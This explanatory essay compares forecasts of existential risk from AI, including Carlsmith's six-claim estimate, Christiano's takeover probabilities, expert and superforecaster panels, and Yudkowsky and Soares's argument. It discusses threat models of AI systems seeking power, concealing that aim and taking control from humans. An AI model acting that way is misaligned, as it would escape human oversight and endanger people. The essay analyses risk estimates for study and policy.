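Few people could tell whether their confidence in one of these claims is 40% or 50%, yet the two results differ by a factor of nearly eight. Random errors would partly cancel out, but a generally gloomy or cheerful outlook would push every estimate the same way. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each claim, his totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

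In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate claims. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later claim, or about routes to catastrophe outside the six claims.

Open Philanthropy had invited outside reviews of a draft, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects those whose authors agreed to publication. Two of the reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, arrived at about a tenth of his figure:

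| Claim | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Failures costing over $1 trillion | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.5%** | **0.4%** |
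| Product if APS systems are certain to be feasible | 7.9% | 2.1% | 1.4% |

Much of the gap came from timing. The bottom row leaves out whether the technology arrives by 2070, and there Carlsmith's figure is only about four to six times the reviewers'. The rest of the gap came from disagreement about danger, and the two reviewers had different reasons for disagreeing. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power.

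Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for unsafe systems and costly failures but expected people to correct the problem more easily than Carlsmith did. He described China as a powerful agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and badly misaligned values. He argued that competition generally keeps such agents in check, and he expected the same of AI. He thought Carlsmith's scenario required either a very sudden jump in AI abilities or many systems deceiving people in the same way over a long time.

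Other reviewers thought the method made the risk look too small. Kokotajlo's median date for the technology was 2030, while Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel doubted it would arrive by 2070. The reviewers weren't chosen to be a representative sample, so their answers are better evidence of how much informed readers can disagree than of what experts generally believe.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also show where people disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spoke with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. In a product like Carlsmith's, replacing 20% with 50% multiplies the answer by 2.5. If two people with those views put the risk at 1% and 50%, most of their disagreement would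 have to be about later steps. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about one such step, how well very capable AI systems would treat people.

### How many steps an argument should have

A person can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough steps that must happen first and multiplying their probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discussed it when he presented his numbers. One cause is that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who has accepted that safe AI is hard to build, and that companies have strong reasons to build AI anyway, should give serious accidents a much higher probability than they would have at the outset. If they keep their original figure, the product will be too low.

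Another cause is a reluctance to give any claim a probability close to 100%. Suppose an event is certain, but a cautious forecaster divides it into ten steps and gives each a probability of 90%. The product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty steps it is about 12%, although the event is still certain.

The conclusion may also be true when one of the steps is false. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded to Carlsmith's draft in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021). One of his concerns was that Carlsmith had treated the risk as conjunctive (everything on the list must happen) when it may be more natural to see it as disjunctive (any one of several things is enough). Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022). He thought Carlsmith had asked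 how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when the better question was how it could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

It matters whether a forecaster multiplies the steps to catastrophe or the steps to safety, because avoiding probabilities near 100% lowers the estimated risk in the first case and raises it in the second. If humanity has to get six things right to be safe, and a forecaster gives each a 90% chance, the chance of safety is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The risk is then 47%, more than nine times Carlsmith's figure, even though the forecaster was optimistic about every step. So the objection is a good reason to distrust a low risk estimate reached by multiplying, but it doesn't establish that a high one is right. That depends on whether there are many separate ways to fail, and whether success at one step makes success at the others more likely.

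Christiano's estimates from 2023 show what a disjunctive calculation looks like. He added up outcomes that he treated as separate:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% |
| Most humans die for another reason around the time powerful AI arrives, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
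| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some other way during the rapid change | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

Carlsmith's 5% covers only part of what Christiano's 46% does. It is only for the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, while most of Christiano's total is for the ten years after powerful AI arrives, whenever that is. Much of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from what each of them was counting.

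Carlsmith accepted that multiplying the probabilities of his six claims gives a lower bound, but he pointed out that people can overlook how much has to happen when an argument has few steps. Someone who gives 30% to the single claim "AI will take over by 2070" may not have noticed that it requires the technology, a reason to build it and the failure of every attempt at correction. Some events do need many things to go a certain way, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

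As a check, he rewrote the argument with three claims. He kept 65% for feasibility, gave 35% to safe systems being much harder to build, and gave 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to the original. He also restated the argument as reasons to expect that things will be fine, and got about 95% for safety. These checks could have caught a careless mistake, but he admitted they were limited because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six claims. Giving the long and short versions to different people would have been a better test.

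### Ranges in place of single values

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) argued that multiplying a single number for each claim hides how uncertain those numbers are. Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote it for a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is invented. His own estimate for an out-of-control AGI was 1.6%.

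The mechanism is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a catastrophe needs three independent steps, and the chance of each is either 10% or 90%, with nothing to indicate which. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But the possible worlds look like this:

| Steps with a 90% chance | How likely this world is | Risk of catastrophe in it |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
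| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 1% in half of the worlds and below 10% in seven out of eight. A single unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely, so most of the 12.5% average comes from the one world in eight where every step is likely.

Bates applied this idea to a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed AGI would be invented. He surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and used the spread of their answers to generate many synthetic forecasts. About a third of these put the risk below 1%, and about 8% put it above 35%. He concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

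The 1.6% summarizes that whole distribution, and it depends on which kind of average he used. He took the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplying the n results together, taking the nth root, and converting the answer back into a probability. The ordinary arithmetic mean of his results was 9.65%, six times as high. In the invented example, the geometric method gives 3.2% instead of 12.5%.

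One critic objected that only the arithmetic mean gives the right probability for betting. If the chance of winning a game is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, a player would win 25% of the time over many games, which is the arithmetic mean. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss would then earn an average of $5 a game. The geometric mean of the odds gives about a 9% chance of winning, so a player who relied on it would turn down the bet, expecting to lose an average of $11 a game.

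The geometric mean is better justified when several forecasters have each given a probability for the same event. The arithmetic mean of one in a thousand and one in ten is about one in twenty, so the lower forecast has little effect, while the geometric mean is one in a hundred. Bates saw reasonable arguments for either method, since his data began as people's opinions, and he insisted that the distribution mattered more than any average of it. But the critic's argument is hard to rebut when the aim is to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. If the steps are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the means, so being unsure about each step doesn't by itself lower the probability people should act on.

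The survey also provides a rough test of the multiple-stage fallacy, because Bates asked for the overall risk as well as the separate steps. The average direct answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The product was lower in both groups, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. Part of that gap may come from multiplying averages rather than each person's own answers, since people who gave a high answer for one step may have given high answers for the others.

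Bates acknowledged that his conclusion holds only if the catastrophe requires every step, like a row of weighted coins that must all come up heads. If Soares is right and any one of several failures is enough, the same mathematics makes high-risk worlds more common than low-risk ones. Bates's practical advice depends less on this assumption. He wanted funders to spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in, starting with whether alignment will be easy. He also didn't think 1.6% was negligible. He wrote that if a doctor told him that donating bone marrow to a stranger carried that risk of death, he would have to think very hard about it.

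### The chance that the argument is wrong

Spreading out the numbers doesn't help if the argument that connects them is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert who calculates the risk of a catastrophe is really giving the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

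P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

They were thinking of cases such as the safety of particle colliders, where physicists had calculated extremely small risks. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at only one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed at one in a thousand as well. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

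The true error rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cited research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They proposed looking for errors separately in the theory, the model built on it and the calculation. The bug that moved AI Futures' median date by nine months was a calculation error. Anyone can check Carlsmith's multiplication in a minute, so the doubts about his figure concern the theory and the choice of steps.

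A one in a thousand chance of a flaw hardly changes a moderate probability. In an example from Ord and colleagues, an estimate changes from 10% to 10.001%. The formula is more useful for Carlsmith's argument, which is far less secure than a physicist's. Here A means that all six of his claims are true, which has a probability of 5.1% and guarantees a catastrophe. In the remaining 94.9% of cases, at least one claim is false, but some of these could still end in catastrophe. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

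Carlsmith thought he would add "a percentage point or two" for catastrophes that happen even though one of his claims is false, which implies a risk of only 1 to 2% if any of the claims is false. If that risk were 5%, the total would be 9.9%, almost double the product of his probabilities. The total therefore depends heavily on a number that he called "especially unprincipled" and that most people who quote the 5% never mention.

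Doubt about an argument raises a very low risk estimate and lowers a very high one, because almost any other answer would be less extreme. Someone whose argument implies a 99% chance of doom, but who allows a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and would put the risk at 50% in that case, should estimate about 94%.

### Christiano's estimates for the next year

Carlsmith's deadline was almost half a century away, but in November 2026 Christiano gave estimates for periods as short as a year. He heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the US military. His definition doesn't require that many people die, though he considered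 that reasonably likely.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the risk of takeover in the next 6 to 12 months, and also got an estimate for superintelligence, which Patel described as "powerful enough to overthrow the government". In the first of his Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, Christiano gave another estimate for takeover, which he compared to a coin flip. The four figures have different conditions:

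| Event | Estimate | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 | One year | Development stays on its current path and nobody slows it |
| AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% | One year | None |
| AI takeover | Significantly more than 10% | One year | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much |
| AI takeover | About 50% | None | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |

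The chance of takeover within a year is the 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence arrives in that year, multiplied by the chance of takeover within the year if it does. The 50% is the wrong number for the second step because it already averages over the possibilities that superintelligence arrives next year, several years later or not at all. Multiplying it by 1 in 3 to get 17% would count the doubt about arrival twice. The 50% also has no one-year deadline, so it includes cases where a system built in the eleventh month takes over in the fourteenth.

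The valid calculation has the same form as the one for a flawed argument. Let S mean that superintelligence arrives within a year and T that a takeover happens within that year, both on the assumption that nobody slows down:

P(T) = P(T given S) × P(S) + P(T given not S) × P(not S)

Christiano put P(S) at about 1 in 3 and gave a floor of 10% for P(T). If a takeover without superintelligence is too unlikely to matter, then P(T given S) must be more than about 30% (0.10 ÷ 0.33). He didn't give this figure, and it assumes that "nobody slows it" and "full speed ahead" are the same condition, which may be wrong.

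Christiano didn't derive his estimates by multiplying steps. He told the audience that no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases could settle whether the risk was 10% or 50%, and that any number was a subjective opinion. His time frames were also imprecise. In the first lecture he put "meaningful risk" within six to 12 months, while BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him in the second as putting "material risk" within six to 18 months.

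Christiano's timelines had shortened since 2023. In Patel's earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He may not have had exactly the same milestone in mind in 2026, but 1 in 3 by late 2027 is clearly much sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him admitting that AI had moved "way faster than I anticipated". His main reasons for the latest revision were that AI systems had become much better at research in mathematics and computer science, and that METR and Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress.

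The chance of takeover is harder to compare, because 50% also appeared in 2023 with another meaning. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave a 50% chance of doom, but the article quoted him as putting the chance of AI takeover at 10 to 20%. In his own breakdown that year, he gave a 22% chance of takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in any way.

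In 2023, Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about 50% in a world that made no effort to prevent one. Of his earlier answers, this is the closest match to his 2026 estimate, which was also about 50%. The similarity suggests that he had changed his mind far more about when powerful AI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be if nobody took precautions. The two conditions aren't identical, since even a company racing ahead would make some effort to keep control of its product. Christiano also said in 2023 that he didn't know exactly what "no intervention" meant, and called this "a pretty serious ambiguity".

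## The case for asking panels of forecasters

Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood, and Christiano said that any number for the risk of takeover was a subjective opinion. A reader who sees only one person's figure can't tell how much it reflects evidence rather than temperament. One remedy is to ask many people the same question and report the median, because errors from one forecaster's gloom and another's cheerfulness partly cancel out.

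A panel has other advantages over a list of p(doom) figures from interviews. Its members all forecast the same outcome by the same deadline. The organisers can pay them for accuracy, at least on questions that resolve soon. They can also ask for written reasons, so that outsiders can see which assumption a high or low answer depends on. Karger argued to 80,000 Hours for tracking such forecasts over time. Repeating a question shows whether events have changed anyone's mind, even before the right answer is known.

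### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants: experts on subjects relevant to existential risk, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on questions that usually resolve within a year or so. Both groups estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, disease and AI, and answered dozens of questions about nearer-term events.

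Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams and could revise their answers. The organisers rewarded persuasion and good explanations as well as good forecasts. They could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they scored long-range forecasts indirectly, by asking participants to predict the other forecasters' answers. This method, called reciprocal scoring, encourages careful thought if careful people tend to end up near the truth, but otherwise it rewards knowing what other people believe. People who do well at it also tend to do well on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether they also do well on questions about the end of the century.

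The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the experts' median was about 3%. The 89 superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population at 2.1%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely to cause a disaster of that size, but that AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the experts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

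Months of debate changed few minds. If each group had treated the other's opinion as strong evidence, their medians should have moved closer together. The superforecasters may have suspected that people who choose to study a danger tend to overestimate it, and the experts may have suspected that the superforecasters didn't know enough about AI. Both suspicions are reasonable, but an outsider can't use them to decide which group to believe.

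The Forecasting Research Institute's later study of a smaller group, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. The concerned participants, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The question defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a rich economy would not count, so both figures omit one of the main outcomes that worry people such as Christiano.

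The participants also looked for questions that would resolve within a few years and might bring the two sides closer. The best one they found would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. This suggests that they disagreed mostly because they had different broad expectations about how the world works, which a few years of news would change little.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

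In 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. The ninth round, in May and June 2026, used the same threshold for catastrophe as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute published the experts' conditional forecasts, and Insider.gr, relaying an article from Bloomberg, gave the forecasts without conditions. These are the medians for a catastrophe caused by AI:

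| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Panelists on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt.

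The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 is almost the same as in the tournament, but their estimate for 2030 has risen from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though nearly half of the period had passed without a catastrophe. The experts' estimate for 2030 fell from 0.35% to 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so these comparisons can't show that particular people changed their minds, but they suggest that superforecasters as a group now see the danger as nearer than they did in 2022.

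LEAP included a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters therefore thought a serious accident more likely than the experts did, but gave a catastrophe less than half the probability that the experts gave it. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it implies that if a harmful event happens by 2050, the chance of a catastrophe by then is about one in 31 for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about whether a disaster would keep growing. In their written reasons, some panelists expected early accidents to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

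The written answers also show that the phrase "caused by AI" is ambiguous. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and about 30% if progress is slow. People who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated pandemics and nuclear war as largely separate. Two people could both expect officials to start a war because they trusted a faulty AI warning, yet record that war under different causes.

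Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of the reasons experts gave for their forecasts in the panel's early rounds. They found that about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a single median shows.

Publishing the questions has let outsiders correct the results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how the panel itself would later judge the pace of AI progress, but at first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities of what would happen. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers objected, and titotal published a full account of the error. Readers could not have found a similar mistake in a p(doom) mentioned on a podcast.

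### Surveys of researchers and risk specialists

The research project AI Impacts asks far more people, but each answers alone and nobody scores the answers. According to its *FAQ*, it surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In December 2024, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%, while a quarter put it at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. The political commentator Richard Hanania concluded that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves outsiders with no consensus to trust. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, since both are far too high to accept.

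Critics have also objected to the question itself. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article about the 2023 survey, argued that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea the survey is trying to measure. Asking everyone the same question makes their answers comparable, but if the wording biases them all in the same direction, a larger sample won't correct the bias.

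In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described a three-round Delphi study at MIT and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. The study covered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. If governments and companies took no additional measures, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to 12%.

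"Catastrophic" meant any of three things: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or a comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from the $10 billion used in a pilot version because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". Readers who saw only that sentence would not have known that an expensive series of cyberattacks could meet the threshold without killing anyone.

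The 18 figures can't be added up either, because the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both of the top two headings. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but if the same few disasters account for most of the risks, it could be little higher than the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance and warned against inferring that it is high.

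Even allowing for the definition, the Delphi figures look high beside LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller kind of harmful event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives about a 16% chance of any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for just one category of risk, with a much higher death threshold. The Delphi study included harms that have no price, and it reported means, which a few very high answers can raise. Its experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that such specialists may be more worried than others and less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

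### How much of the spread has an explanation

The Irish Times quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She compares the tournament's 0.38% with a 2023 estimate by nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. She suspects, however, that the superforecasters are closer to the truth.

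The two numbers differ by a factor of 80, but they don't answer the same question. The higher one allows an extra century and doesn't require everyone to die. The surveys and panels make it possible to see roughly how much such differences matter, by changing one thing at a time:

| What differs | What stays the same | Lower | Higher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: extinction, or the death of a tenth of humanity | Tournament superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
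| Deadline: 2030 or 2100 | LEAP experts, death of a tenth of humanity | 0.3% | 5% | 17 |
| Condition: slow or rapid AI progress | LEAP experts, death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Respondents: superforecasters or experts | Tournament, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Respondents: superforecasters or experts | LEAP, death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.4% | 5% | 2.1 |
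| Individuals: lower or upper quartile | AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, December 2024 | 1% | 25% | 25 |

Differences in outcome and deadline explain a good deal of the variation in headline figures, so a wide range is poor evidence of cluelessness on its own. Véliz's point is much stronger for the last row, where members of one profession answered the same survey and a quarter of them gave answers at least 25 times as high as another quarter did. Clarifying the terms is unlikely to remove a gap that large.

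### AI forecasters and a ladder of losses

Panels of people are slow and expensive. In September 2026, Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Tetlock that uses AI forecasters instead. An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that takes it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a test of one from FutureSearch on whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a 7% chance after five. A second AI forecaster gave 8.8%.

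By the summer of 2026, AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary questions. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute no longer found a statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two on ForecastBench. AI forecasters also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition then under way. The author compares the competition results to exhibition matches and says that AI forecasters are still sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply the rules of probability.

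AIRO's forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The estimate for a loss of that size from any cause is 8.5% by 2050. Harford gives only upper limits for the AI estimates, but they are compatible with those of LEAP's experts (0.3% and 2%).

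Unlike extinction, the smaller losses can be used to test the forecasters, because they may happen within a few years. Their frequency might also help in estimating the frequency of larger ones, though this is difficult. From a thousand deaths to 800 million is about six tenfold steps. If, hypothetically, each step makes a disaster half as likely, one in 64 disasters that kill a thousand people grows to the largest size (0.5⁶). If each step makes it a fifth as likely, only about one in 15,600 does (0.2⁶). Observers could learn something about the first step or two from real accidents, but the estimate depends on all six.

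A catastrophe might also come from a different process than smaller disasters, which LEAP's panelists expected to come mainly from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. In the scenarios that worry Carlsmith and Christiano, AI systems seek power, and a system that was good at hiding this would cause few small accidents beforehand. A decade with few small disasters would therefore be much less reassuring about takeover than about power grid failures. An early failed attempt by an AI to seize power would be very informative, almost regardless of how much money was lost.

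Most useful questions about AI risk are also conditional, such as whether a certain law would reduce the danger. Around 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there later told Astral Codex Ten that in 2026 AI forecasters still seemed worse than the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but that they expected gradual improvement. They were preparing a test to measure the difference.

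A correct conditional forecast may still mislead a government. If countries pass strict AI laws mainly after frightening accidents, a forecaster could rightly give a higher chance of catastrophe where such laws exist, even if the laws reduce the risk. Separating the effect of the laws from the danger that prompted them requires comparing otherwise similar worlds. An AI forecaster could examine far more combinations of factors than a person would (ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024). The institute's researchers are testing the idea with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

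There is almost no evidence on how accurate AI forecasters are on long-range questions. One study checked forecasts over 25 years, but people made them. An AI trained on today's internet can't be tested fairly on the past few decades because its training data includes what happened. Both human and AI superforecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's researchers, telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve this, because it then gives higher numbers for everything to do with AI without working out the consequences. A forecast of catastrophe by 2050 depends most on looking far ahead and predicting AI progress, so the fact that AI forecasters match people on next month's elections only weakly supports AIRO's figures.

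### What averaging can and can't correct

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that nearly 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox at a country fair, and that the middle guess was within 1% of the actual weight. Everyone in the crowd had seen the ox, but they made different mistakes, many of which cancelled out.

How far this works depends on how much the members' errors have in common. If σ is the typical error of one forecaster, N the number of forecasters and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two, then the typical error of their average is:

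σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

If 100 forecasters make uncorrelated errors, their average has a tenth of one person's typical error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average has 55% of one person's error, and recruiting 10,000 people instead of 100 leaves it at 55%. The remaining error comes from mistakes the forecasters share. Panelists read the same papers, and none of them has seen an AI catastrophe. AI forecasters may have even more in common because companies often build them on the same few models, so estimates of 7% and 8.8% from two of them are weaker confirmation than they look.

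Forecasters on a panel can also share a method. FutureSearch's answer about colds rested on a list of conditions that "all must succeed simultaneously". If many AI forecasters reason about takeover in that way, the whole panel could commit the multiple-stage fallacy Yudkowsky described.

Incentives also have limits, because the usual scoring rule, the Brier score, barely distinguishes between small probabilities. A forecaster who believes 0.1% but states 1% can expect a score only 0.000081 worse ((0.01 − 0.001)²), even though the stated risk is ten times what the forecaster believes. Karger told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows how to get reliable answers from people about very low probabilities. This problem is more serious for the superforecasters' 0.38% than it would be for an estimate of 30%.

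Even if its median forecast is wrong, a panel can reveal that two groups disagree about whether disasters grow, or that near-term worry has risen since 2022. Narayanan advises LEAP and thinks it extremely valuable, but in Normal Tech he and Kapoor still reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy. Someone who has to choose a number anyway has good reason to prefer the median of a carefully run panel to a single executive's opinion. But the choice of panel can matter as much as the pooling. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament as putting the probability of extinction from AI at roughly 3%, which was the experts' estimate and about eight times the superforecasters'.

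A low median is also easy to misuse when arguing against regulation. As another of Hanania's readers pointed out, some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. In the 2026 round of LEAP, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If their low estimates of catastrophe assume that governments will act, a government that cites those estimates as a reason to do nothing makes the risk higher than they estimated.

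## The case for arguing from trends and mechanisms without a date

The Forecasting Research Institute can compare its panelists' answers because every question has a deadline. Many of the people who worry most about AI refuse to set one. These people make two different arguments, though critics tend to call them all vague. One is a trend-based claim that AI has been improving quickly and will keep improving. The other, a mechanism argument, is that a certain kind of AI would be dangerous because of how it works or how developers train it, whether it arrives in 2027 or in 2090.

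Someone can accept the claim about the trend without accepting the claim about the mechanism, or the reverse. An investor can expect AI to keep improving at its present speed and see no danger in that, while a philosopher can think that superintelligence is a century away and would kill everyone. If AI progress stalled for five years, the investor would be wrong, but the philosopher would have no reason to change her mind. She would have to reconsider if researchers found a dependable way to control AI systems smarter than themselves, though the investor would not.

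### Why Yudkowsky and Soares name no year

The best-known mechanism argument of recent years is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. "It" is a superintelligence, and their claim covers any superintelligence that somebody builds with methods and knowledge close to today's. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can read its goals off those numbers.
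2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things, but what it ends up wanting may have little to do with what its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans invented contraception.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to interfere. The AI would not need to hate people to take what they need to live.
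4. People would lose a conflict with something much more capable than they are.
5. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first failure to control an AI that can defeat humanity would also be the last.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is much easier to predict than the date. They compare it to an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which anyone can predict will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. The date depends on money, laws and future discoveries. Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even inventors misjudge timing. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

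Their proposed remedy, an international halt, doesn't need a date either. Nobody knows which system will be the first that people can't control, so they want the halt in place before anyone builds it.

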